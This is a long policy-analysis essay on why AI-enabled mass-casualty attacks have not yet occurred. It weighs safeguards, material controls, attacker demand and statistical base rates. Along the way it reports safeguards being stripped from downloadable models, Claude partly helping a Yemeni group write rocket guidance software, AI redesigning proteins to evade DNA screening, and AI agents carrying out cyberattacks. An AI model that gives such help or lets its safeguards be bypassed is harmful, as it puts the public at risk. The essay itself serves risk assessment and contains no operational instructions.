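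Three in five models failed the October test. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That is a strict standard for a test with hundreds of questions. The figure may also depend heavily on which versions the researchers tested. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a report on the same results by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, links the failures to models without their original safeguards. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after modification. The result therefore doesn't show that three in five ordinary chatbots help terrorists.

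Safeguards are weakest on models that anyone can download. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the July pilot, concludes that safeguards can probably be removed from all such models.

However, a model that will answer may still not give useful answers. A modified version of Llama 3.1 8B was also the most helpful to criminals in the fraud tests by Mai and colleagues, but even when requests had an innocent pretext, it averaged only 3.26 out of six for usable material, where three means a draft that still needs work. The benchmark mainly measures whether a model will answer, and an attacker also needs the answer to be correct.

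### Leaks without attacks

If safeguards were the only obstacle, serious attackers who got past them should have succeeded. Auditors, researchers, militants and anonymous members of the public have all got past safeguards, yet no known mass-casualty attack has depended on help from AI. The simplest explanation is that information is not enough. This inference is strongest for explosives, because developers added safeguards for them later than for biology, and GAO got past those safeguards within hours.

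A weapons programme in northern Yemen fits the same pattern. Its members used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Despite getting a good deal of help, they still had no working weapon, as far as Anthropic knows. The fault could have been in the software, though, in which case better information might have fixed it.

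The inference fails if the safeguards deterred the attackers who mattered. An auditor whose account is suspended loses a few minutes, but an attacker has to wonder whether the company has told the police. The arrest in Sydney shows that chatbot conversations can reach the police. Someone as wary of leaving a trail as Aum Shinrikyo was when it looked for bacteria might never ask a chatbot for help.

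Tests of safeguards can't measure this kind of deterrence. Suppose testers get past a chatbot's safeguards 60% of the time, and eight of ten serious attackers stay away because they fear detection. If the other two succeed at the same rate as the testers, an average of 1.2 attackers get help. The safeguards would then keep almost 90% of the attackers from getting help, despite failing 60% of the tests.

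The violent people whose AI use is known have shown little such caution. Boko Haram's factions used several commercial chatbots, and lone attackers have left long histories in their accounts. But this is a biased sample, since anyone who avoided chatbots out of caution wouldn't be in it. Most of these people also wanted help with guns, bombs and tactics, which developers have guarded less closely than biology. Deterrence therefore looks like a poor explanation for the lack of AI-enabled mass-casualty bombings. It remains a plausible part of the explanation for the lack of biological attacks, because monitoring is tighter there and a novice would need months of help.

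Fear of detection would also do little to stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation. Safeguards alone could explain the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks only if those models were too weak to help or attackers didn't know about them. Both may have been true in 2024, but they become less likely as downloadable models improve.

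### Material controls

The safeguard and physical-bottleneck explanations overlap in the case of *material controls*, which are legal and commercial checks on dangerous goods, such as limits on who may buy the ingredients of explosives. These controls are safeguards because people designed them to prevent misuse, but they are also physical bottlenecks because they work by making materials hard to get.

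The screening of DNA orders is a good example of a safeguard that limits access to materials. A genetic sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes the molecule, and researchers usually order it from a commercial provider. Chan and colleagues describe this step as a critical control point between design and physical reality. They recommend that providers verify their customers, in addition to comparing orders with databases of dangerous sequences as they do now. If a provider turns down an order from someone with perfect instructions, the buyer lacks the material only because the provider screened the order.

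These checks have gaps. Screening has relied mainly on resemblance to known hazards, providers differ in how thoroughly they screen, and one provider can't normally see what a customer has ordered from another. Researchers have shown that AI can redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software misses them, although revised software caught substantially more of them. AI can therefore weaken a physical bottleneck by making a forbidden order look harmless. Desktop machines that make DNA could weaken it further, because buyers would no longer need an outside provider.

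Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly when ChatGPT Agent came out that materials are less of a barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear and radiological ones. As Nolan reports, he argued that security in biology therefore depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. If so, model safeguards matter more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a nuclear attacker with perfect instructions would still need material that governments guard closely.

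Some of the physical barriers in biology arose without any deliberate policy. Anthropic describes the old cost and difficulty of obtaining materials as a "passive" biodefence, which cheaper DNA synthesis and standard kits have weakened. As that protection shrinks, deliberate checks on orders and customers have to replace it. Step 5 of the argument could therefore be true today and become false without any improvement in AI, because materials got cheaper or companies stopped checking who was buying them.

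## The case that few people want to carry out such attacks

People who already know how to handle dangerous microbes almost never use them to attack anyone, and the obvious explanation is that they don't want to. If nearly everyone else is the same, the formula N × h × w gives a low number of attacks because N, the number of people who would attempt one, is tiny. There could then still be no attacks even if AI helped a lot and the laboratory work were fairly easy.

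Fraud attracts far more people because it pays. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) cites estimates that scams and fraud brought in more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2024. Such totals are very rough, but narrower estimates are also very large. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that people in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Geo News' *Crime gangs snare more than $88bn in scams in Asia-Pacific, says UN* (2026).

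Fraudsters can also choose where to work. UNODC describes gangs "jurisdiction shopping" for places with weak governance, and moving from Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific islands and parts of Africa when police put pressure on them. In September 2025 a Chinese court did sentence 11 people to death over scam operations in Myanmar. But *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes concerns that too few perpetrators face prosecution and that compounds often reopen or move after a raid.

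Mass murder usually earns nothing and ends with the attacker dead or in prison. The Las Vegas bomber killed himself, police shot the New Orleans attacker dead, and the US government executed the main Oklahoma City bomber. The argument holds even if attackers are irrational, as long as money tempts many more people than killing strangers does.

### Counting the offenders

The usual estimate for the number of people working in South-East Asia's scam compounds is 300,000. OHCHR treats this as a minimum, while The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) gives it as a maximum for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The two figures are probably not independent, and OHCHR based its figure partly on a study from May 2024. In 2023, the UN estimated that there were at least 120,000 people in Myanmar's compounds and around 100,000 in Cambodia's, according to UNOG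 Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*.

Most of these people never wanted to commit fraud, so they don't count towards demand. OHCHR reports that recruiters deceived the majority about the work or the conditions. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound, according to UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026). Others came knowingly, some as petty criminals after easy money and some because they were desperate for the pay. Nobody knows how many did, but one in ten would be 30,000 willing workers, plus the people who run the compounds and the fraudsters who work elsewhere.

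The best counts of people seeking CBRN weapons come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 events between 1990 and 2017 in which someone outside a government planned, sought or used such a weapon. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the database's successor, which lists 593 events up to June 2024, or about 17 a year worldwide. Only 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Individuals acting alone were behind 14.2% of the events, or about 84 in 35 years.

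Chemical and biological attacks make up a very small share of all terrorist attacks. Ouvry, a company that sells protective equipment, analysed 201,183 events over 49 years, apparently from the Global Terrorism Database, which START also runs. Attackers used explosives in nearly half and firearms in 32%. They used chemical weapons in 344, or 0.17%, and biological weapons in 36. Ouvry's commercial interest gives it more reason to overstate the chemical and biological counts than to understate them.

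| Count | Period | Number | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam workers in South-East Asia (OHCHR) | At one time, mid-2020s | At least 300,000 people | Includes a majority whom recruiters deceived; hard to check |
| CBRN plots, attempts and attacks (Binder) | 1990 to June 2024 | 593 events | Counts events, not people; public sources only |
| CBRN attacks and attempted attacks (Binder) | 1990 to June 2024 | 284 events | Includes insurgents and minor attacks |
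| Chemical and biological terrorist attacks (Ouvry) | 49 years | 344 and 36 events | Leaves out plots that never became attacks |

The scam figure counts people at one moment and the CBRN figures count events over decades, so they must be converted to be compared. If each of the 593 events involved ten different people, that would be about 170 people a year, compared with 30,000 willing scam workers in one region under the assumption above. Better data are unlikely to reverse a difference this large.

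START's count overstates in some ways how many people want to commit mass murder. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an insurgency, where a group may use a crude chemical against soldiers as one more battlefield weapon. Another 22 were attacks by opponents of abortion. Many of those presumably used butyric acid, a foul-smelling chemical that can close a clinic but seldom kills. The 284 attacks are known to have killed 546 people through CBRN effects, an average of fewer than two per attack, although the death toll is unknown in 28 cases.

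The count is also incomplete. Binder's team used only public sources, so it missed any plot that security services have kept secret, and anyone who considered a biological attack, decided it was hopeless and told nobody. START records purely criminal cases, such as poisonings for money, in a separate database, so the count excludes them too.

The wider record includes about 4,100 terrorist attacks a year, and many of the attackers were trying to kill people, so willingness to kill strangers is not all that rare. The argument therefore needs a narrower claim, either that few people want to kill hundreds at once or that few of those who do would choose an exotic weapon.

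### Why violent groups prefer simple weapons

In the 1970s the Provisional IRA, an armed republican group in Northern Ireland, began timing its bombs with the Memopark, a cheap Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. Terrorism scholars use cases like this to argue that attackers are inventive mostly in finding new uses for ordinary products, and seldom work with the most advanced technology. While Western leaders were warning about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, many terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles.

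The scholars judge a technology's appeal to terrorists on three criteria. *Capability* is what it can do, or what the attacker believes it can do. *Availability* is how easily the attacker can get and use it. *Effect* is what it achieves, including the physical damage and the impression it makes on an audience. A homemade bomb does reasonably well on all three. A pathogen might kill far more people, but it is hard to get and use. Its victims may also fall ill days later without anyone realising there has been an attack, which is a serious drawback for a group that wants publicity.

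Chatbots are widely available, and so far they have mostly made propaganda and research quicker. On this view, terrorists will use AI much as other people do, to save time on things they were already doing. That would produce more AI-enabled bombings and shootings, but not necessarily any biological attacks.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, count a lack of desire as a separate barrier to catastrophic terrorism. Groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, money and legitimacy, and indiscriminate violence risks turning that population against them. A contagious disease would be an especially indiscriminate weapon, since it could kill the families of a group's own members.

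Fear of losing supporters does not restrain all attackers equally, however. Boko Haram has massacred villagers in the region where it recruits, and an apocalyptic cult may not care what outsiders think. The argument is weakest for lone attackers, who have no supporters to lose. They also have the most to gain from a chatbot's advice, because they have no comrades to ask.

The preference for simple weapons is also weak evidence about demand because it may reflect the difficulty of using other weapons rather than a lack of interest in them. One of the lists behind the three criteria, by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, has nine properties that make a weapon attractive. They include being reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user, which mostly make a weapon easier to get or use. Nobody has tested the list empirically, but if it is roughly right, terrorists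 avoid biological weapons largely because such weapons are difficult. Some of the scholars who argue from this preference themselves attribute the rarity of chemical, biological and radiological attacks largely to the difficulty of making and delivering the weapons.

The parking timer example can therefore support either side. It shows that terrorists like tools that are cheap, easy to find and made for some other purpose, and a chatbot is all three. If AI and cheaper laboratory equipment ever made a biological weapon as simple as a bomb, this preference for convenience would no longer steer terrorists away from it.

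The apparent absence of destructive cyberattacks by terrorists is better evidence that something besides physical difficulty puts them off. Such attacks need almost no physical work, and governments have warned about them for years, yet nobody has confidently attributed one to a terrorist organisation. One reason is that a bomb produces a more vivid result for less trouble. A lack of hacking skill may also be part of the reason, but a group that badly wanted this kind of attack could presumably have hired skilled hackers by now.

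### The few who would

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that it isn't safe to rely on how few people want to carry out such attacks. He imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Most people would never use one, but human motives vary so widely that a few would, even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". They could include people who want revenge, people with a religious or political vision of the end of the world, and people with delusions. Bostrom adds that one such attack would draw attention to the idea and so inspire imitators.

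The share of people who want to carry out such attacks could be small and still matter, because the world has eight billion people. One in ten million would be 800 people. They would do little damage as long as hardly any of them had the means.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 has the skills to make a weapon that could kill hundreds, and that having those skills is unrelated to wanting to kill. Among 800 people who want to kill, the expected number with the skills is 800 divided by 100,000, or 0.008, so most likely none of them has the skills. If AI gave the same ability to one person in 100, the expected number would be eight.

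| Share of people with the ability | People with the ability | Expected number who are also willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 8 |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 800 |

The number of willing people is the same in every row, so the absence of attacks in the top row doesn't show that nobody wants to carry one out. So far, the people willing to carry out an attack may not have been the people able to. The two groups could overlap even less than the table assumes, because a career in virology takes years of patience and cooperation, and people who have managed it usually have a lot to lose.

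Consistent with this, Binder finds that the people in START's database generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Sophisticated biological cases are extremely uncommon, and Binder describes them as limited to crimes involving insiders. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, if guilty, would be one of the few people with both the skill and the desire to carry out a biological attack.

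Governments can be capable of such attacks and still unwilling to carry them out. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons and prepared several diseases for use, but is not known to have used them for mass killing. Japan did kill large numbers of Chinese civilians with such weapons during the Second World War, but most states that built them decided that using them was not worth the risk of retaliation or of infecting their own side. Those risks matter much less to someone who has no country to protect and expects to die anyway.

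Kempkey and colleagues think AI could affect how many attacks are attempted as well as how many succeed. They split the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of those that do. A plotter can consult a chatbot without confiding in another person, who might be an informant. People without training or an organisation could then attempt attacks that would otherwise be beyond them. Kempkey and colleagues call a rise in attempts a "realistic possibility" in the near term, which means roughly 40 to 50% on the British intelligence scale they use. They rate it as likely once AI agents can do more of the work. Neither rating covers how large the rise would be.

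A reasonable objection to the worst case is that many of the 800 might give up or change their minds. An attack with a pathogen would take months of dull, careful work, and someone who wants to destroy the world on a bad day may not want to every day for a year. AI could also weaken this protection by doing more of the dull work, but someone would still have to stay committed while ordering supplies and trying again after failures.

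### Demand as an effect of difficulty

The number of people who attempt something depends partly on whether they think it will work. Very few people plan to rob a central bank, partly because they expect to fail. A strong physical bottleneck can therefore make it look as if few people want to carry out a biological attack, because those who want to but think it is hopeless never try.

Suppose 1,000 people would kill hundreds if they were sure of succeeding, but they differ in how much risk of failure they would accept. Ten would try with a 1% chance of success, 100 with a 10% chance and 500 with a 50% chance. The table assumes that they judge their chances correctly.

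| Chance of success | People who try | Successful attacks | Successful attacks if only ten people ever tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 5 |

If ten people attempted an attack when the chance of success was 1%, an observer would conclude that only ten people wanted to carry one out. If AI then raised the chance to 10%, a forecast based on those ten would predict ten times as many successful attacks. But better odds would also lead more people to try, and if ten times as many did, successful attacks would increase a hundredfold. Multiplying the past number of attempts by the new success rate could therefore greatly underestimate the number of successful attacks.

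Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the mistake of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They suggest that one team write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. This would at least stop people from treating an unprecedented attack as impossible. But the underwriters would still have to guess how many people would attempt one, which is the number in dispute.

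Hearing that a weapon is easy to make can lead people to want it, even if it is no easier to make than before. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda then spent significant resources on chemical and biological weapons, but has never shown a serious ability to use them. Loud warnings that chatbots can teach anyone to make a plague could have the same effect, whether or not they are true.

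The trend in attempts is the best evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain why few people want to carry out such attacks. Since the 1990s, technical information has moved online and DNA has become much cheaper. If difficulty were the main thing keeping people from trying, attempts should have increased. Binder instead reports that ideologically motivated CBRN events rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000, with some exceptions. No year since 2017 has had more than ten.

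The decline could have other causes. Police and intelligence services took terrorism much more seriously after the attacks of September 2001, which may have raised the risk of getting caught faster than technology made attacks easier. Cheaper DNA also makes little difference to someone who can't use it. And some recent events may still be missing, because cases often become public years later. Even so, if many people had been waiting for attacks to become somewhat easier, there should have been some sign of it in a quarter of a century.

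The exceptions to the decline suggest that a few groups do have a strong and lasting desire to carry out such attacks. Binder traces most of the surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and its successor, Islamic State, between 2014 and 2017. These groups had people and money, and Islamic State also held territory. Their attacks rose and fell with their strength, as one would expect if they wanted to attack all along but could only do so when they had the capacity. But many other armed groups had money or territory in the same decades and used chemicals far less, if at all.

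### Evidence that could separate the two

If people want to carry out biological attacks but find them too difficult, some should say so, and a few have. In 2014 a laptop that had belonged to an Islamic State member turned out to contain a 19-page document on biological weapons, and the manifesto of the Norwegian bomber Anders Breivik advocated them. Such material shows interest, but people also boast and fantasise. Spending money or taking a risk, for instance by enrolling in a course or trying to buy equipment, is stronger evidence.

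Abandoned and failed plots are more informative. START's database has 309 events that never became attacks, and Binder thinks such cases may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. What they show here depends on why each plot ended. A plotter who gave up because the cultures kept dying is evidence of a physical bottleneck, while one who lost interest or had a change of heart is evidence of weak demand. An arrest doesn't support either explanation. In Cologne in 2018, German police arrested an Islamic State sympathiser who had already produced a plant toxin and was planning a bombing with it. In the 1990s, an anti-government group in Minnesota also made a toxin before the police intervened. These people wanted to carry out attacks and had completed at least one physical step without AI, although a plant toxin is much easier to make than a contagious virus.

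The share of plots that became attacks varies widely by ideology. Only two of the 22 events in the database involving right-wing extremists were attacks, compared with all 22 of the anti-abortion events. The obvious explanation is that people carry out their plans when the weapon is easy and fail when it is hard. The anti-abortion figure may also be high partly because failures are missing from the database, since nobody is likely to report an abandoned plan to make a clinic smell bad. Binder recommends more detailed case studies of individual plots, which would help with this.

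A switch to an easier weapon is probably the clearest sign that difficulty kept an attacker from using a harder one. When Aum Shinrikyo failed with bacteria and relied on sarin instead, it showed that it still wanted to kill people and that difficulty had affected its choice. Someone who buys a rifle without considering anything else provides no such evidence about biological weapons. Investigators could distinguish the two cases using search histories, notebooks and chat logs, and Binder asks for research on how attackers come to choose CBRN weapons over conventional ones. If many people who carried out shootings and bombings had first looked into pathogens and given up, making the work easier would probably lead many more people to try biological weapons.

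The two explanations also imply different trends as AI improves. If difficulty is deterring people who want to carry out attacks, attempts should rise before successful attacks do, and police should find more half-built laboratories and suspicious orders. If hardly anyone wants to carry out attacks, attempts should stay roughly flat even as the models improve. START's published count can't yet show which is happening, because it ends in June 2024, about a year before developers released the first models they thought might need special biological safeguards.

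## The case that it is too early to tell

Biological and chemical attacks that hurt hundreds of people were very rare before chatbots existed, so we should expect a few years without one, whatever makes them rare. People who think it is too early to tell can accept that safeguards, the difficulty of the physical work and the small number of people who want to carry out such attacks all matter. They object only to treating the absence of attacks so far as evidence for any one of these explanations.

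Some go further and expect attacks to follow as models improve and attackers learn to use them. They may be right, but the record so far is short and is no better evidence for their prediction than for the view that the risk is low.

### What two quiet years can show

Suppose that one kind of attack happened on average once every 20 years before AI, and that capable models have been available for two years. Both numbers are illustrative. If attacks happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × years), the standard Poisson formula. At the old rate of 0.05 attacks a year, the chance of seeing none in two years is e^(−0.05 × 2), or about 90%.

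| What AI did to the rate | Attacks a year | Chance of none in two years | Likelihood ratio in favour of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 90% | 1 |
| Doubled it | 0.1 | 82% | 1.1 |
| Multiplied it by ten | 0.5 | 37% | 2.5 |
| Multiplied it by 100 | 5 | 0.005% | About 20,000 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of two quiet years if AI had no effect, divided by their probability if AI had the effect in that row. Someone who began by thinking "no effect" and "ten times" equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of about 71%. If the alternative is a doubling, that probability rises only from 50% to 52%. A single attack in the same period would be stronger evidence than the two quiet years, favouring "ten times" over "no effect" by about four to one, whether or not AI had a part in it.

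Even if we don't assume a base rate, zero attacks in two years rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 1.5 a year, because at that rate the chance of two years without an attack is e^(−3), or about 5%. An average of one attack every nine months would still be compatible with the record.

Fraud, by contrast, is common. Americans file about a million internet crime complaints a year, or nearly 20,000 a week, and chance alone would move the weekly figure by only a few hundred. If fraud doubled, the increase would be obvious within weeks, even though some victims report late. It would take longer to establish that AI was the cause.

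The same arithmetic shows why we can't infer from the absence of attacks what is preventing them. If the rate is 0.05 attacks a year, the chance of two years without one is 90%, whether physical work, safeguards or low demand has kept the rate that low. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is 1, so someone who gave each a one in three chance beforehand should still do so. The two years without an attack are strong evidence only against the claim that AI has already made such attacks common.

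This argument assumes that attacks are rare, which is reasonable for biological weapons but not for bombs and guns. Suppose again that the world has 20 mass-casualty attacks of all kinds a year. If AI mattered in one in ten of them, we would expect four AI-enabled attacks in two years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. If it mattered in 2.2% of them, the AI share of American internet crime complaints, the chance of seeing none would be 41%. Provided that investigators would have noticed AI's role, the record is already long enough to cast doubt on a large role for AI in conventional attacks, but not on a small one.

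The formula also assumes a constant rate of attacks, but AI models change over time. Carpenter and colleagues start from the same Poisson process in their model of catastrophic losses, then extend it to risks that emerge or change over time. If AI multiplied the rate by ten but only in the last six months of the two years, the chance of seeing no attack would be 72%, and the likelihood ratio in favour of "no effect" would fall from 2.5 to about 1.25.

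### How long attacks take to prepare

The first models with upgraded biological safeguards came out only about a year and a half ago, so two years slightly overstates how long capable models have existed. The Arup thieves needed about a week to get their money, but someone who began work on a weapon when those models came out may still be preparing.

According to START, members of terrorist groups in the United States were arrested an average of 370 days after their first act of preparation, while people acting alone were arrested after more than 1,900 days. A lone attacker who started preparing in the middle of 2025 and was arrested after that long would be caught in the autumn of 2030. *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (2015) describes the data, which cover 264 completed or prevented incidents since 1980.

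These times probably overstate how long an attack takes, because they end with an arrest. Someone may prepare each attack quickly but carry out several before the police catch them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) adds that it is unclear how much illegal activity lone actors engaged in during those years.

Preparation time also varies widely with the kind of attack. The University of Arkansas' *Research Reveals Patterns of Terrorist Preparation* describes The Family, an environmental group of about 20 people that did 85% of its preparation within six days of an attack. International terrorists usually took more than six months.

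The weapons that worry AI developers take longer, but not always years. Righetti's report includes a review of 13 CBRN plots since the Second World War. At least six lasted three months or more, three lasted a year and one lasted two years. Police stopped many of them, so the plotters might have needed much longer to finish. Aum Shinrikyo, which did finish a chemical weapon, released sarin on the subway about five years after it began its biological programme.

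A delay of this kind makes the years without an attack even less informative. If every attack takes a year to prepare, only plots that began in the first of the two years could have led to an attack by now, so the likelihood ratio against a tenfold increase falls from 2.5 to about 1.6. If preparation takes two years, the ratio falls to 1, and the absence of attacks is not evidence either way about AI's effect.

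But most people who started planning an attack in 2025 have probably given up already, so the number of hidden plotters isn't necessarily growing. Righetti uses past plots, expert surveys and studies of how long people stick to things like diets to estimate that the number of plotters still working halves each time the length of the project doubles. Of the people who put in at least a month, only about 8% would still be working after a year and roughly 4% after two, with a plausible range of 1% to 20% for the two-year figure.

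AI could also shorten the work, which would matter because most people give up. Righetti imagines ten plotters, eight of whom would give up after one month and two after three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow enough attempts for a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.8. If AI let everyone fit three months of attempts into one month, all ten would have a 50% chance, and the expected number would be five.

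It is hard to argue both that AI helps attackers a great deal and that long preparation explains the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks so far. If AI makes preparation much faster, the first attacks should come sooner than past preparation times suggest.

### The delay in AI-assisted hacking

As late as 2025, people were asking why there was so little AI-assisted cybercrime. Hacking needs almost no physical work, it pays, and many people already do it, so it seemed an obvious use for AI.

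The answer was still unclear in the autumn of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen a matching increase in attacks on the weaknesses those fixes addressed.

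Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to attackers taking control of systems. If the agency is right about the timing, the rise had already begun when the 3 November article came out. The earlier reports may still have been right, because AI-assisted attacks can increase even if total attacks don't grow as fast as the number of newly found weaknesses. But even specialists who watch for these attacks every day can evidently take weeks to recognise a change.

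The NCSC attributes the rise to software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal access through resellers. The software was originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. The weaknesses it exploits are not new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), but the agents search more thoroughly than people do and cost little to run. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that an attacker had given an agent only rudimentary instructions, and that within 90 minutes it had broken into a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

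The same analyst said that many attackers were using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. This suggests that the models were good enough for a while before the software around them was. A model's release may therefore be the wrong date from which to start counting years without a mass-casualty attack, because attackers may first need other people to build convenient tools.

The precedent has limits. Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a number of attacks, and the agents make so much noise on a network that defenders easily detect them, so the NCSC may have noticed a fairly small increase. Hackers can also try thousands of targets a day, so better tools quickly raise the number of incidents. A similar change in biological attacks could take decades to appear in the record. Not every predicted wave of attacks arrives, and the predicted wave of destructive cyberattacks by terrorists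 apparently still hasn't.

### What forecasters expect

Since the record can't show whether AI has raised the risk, researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming 13 possible advances in AI and various safeguards.

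| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The strong safeguards would require developers to keep the most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers. The experts thought that together these would remove almost 90% of the increase in risk. But they were judging measures that would cover the whole industry, and the world seems some way from that, given the open models the NCSC describes.

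Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts' answers are taken literally, their median forecast should then have risen to 1.5% a year. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters later that year, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents and the exact definition of an outbreak differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, people may react less to an advance once it happens than they predicted they would.

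The later survey also asked for predictions about the Active Site laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and virologists expected 40%, but only 5.2% did. Forecasters have therefore underestimated how fast AI would master written tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. After they learned the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

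Righetti used a different method and reached similar numbers. The model starts with the number of people who have the education and money to make a virus. It multiplies that number by the shares who could do the laboratory work, avoid being stopped and want to try, and by the chance that an outbreak would spread. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five, and epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. If AI greatly improved both laboratory skill and planning, Righetti estimates that the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, which includes the possibility that AI makes no difference.

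If these forecasts are even roughly right, two years without an epidemic is almost no evidence against them. The chance of that is 99.4% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 97% if it is 1.5%. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to one.

That also makes the forecasts almost impossible to check. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that testing predictions of rare events against the past reveals little. In a 2005 survey organised by US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%, a forecast that neither an attack nor the absence of one could have proved wrong. Specialists can also reach very different conclusions from similar models, as they have about nuclear terrorism. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, a quarter of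 respondents initially put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The medians usefully summarise informed opinion but do not measure the risk itself.

### How long would be long enough?

An explanation is unsatisfying if no number of years without an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack would count against it. If someone said in 2024 that it was too early to tell, says so again in 2026 and plans to say so in 2036, critics can fairly ask how many years without an attack would change their mind.

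The larger the effect someone believes AI has, the sooner a lack of attacks would count against their view. With the illustrative base rate of 0.05 attacks a year, and a likelihood ratio of 20 to one as the standard of proof, about seven months without an attack would count against a hundredfold increase. The wait would be nearly seven years for a tenfold increase, 15 years for a fivefold increase and 60 years for a doubling. Someone who thinks the models of mid-2025 made biological attacks ten times as likely should therefore give up that view in about 2032 if there has been no attack, or a year later if they allow a year for preparation. Someone who believes in a doubling can't reasonably offer a date, but should admit that their view rests on something other than the record of attacks.

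People can also claim indefinitely that it is too early to tell if they restart the waiting period with each new model. This is partly justified, because a year without an attack when models are weak is poor evidence about strong ones. But anyone who downloaded a model in 2025 can still use it in 2035, so each further year without an attack is slightly more reason to think that the older models, at least, were not enough to enable one.

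Governments can't wait 60 years to find out. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst for the rarest events, so studying more frequent events is one way to reduce it.

Suppose that smaller attacks of some kind happened five times a year before AI. In two years we would expect ten at the old rate and 20 if AI had doubled it. A count of exactly ten would be more than 20 times as likely if AI had no effect as it would be if AI had doubled the rate, so two years would be enough for a test that takes 60 years with the rarer attacks. But a smaller attack may not need the materials, skill or patience that a larger one does, so AI could make one kind much more common without affecting the other.

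## Other crimes that separate the explanations

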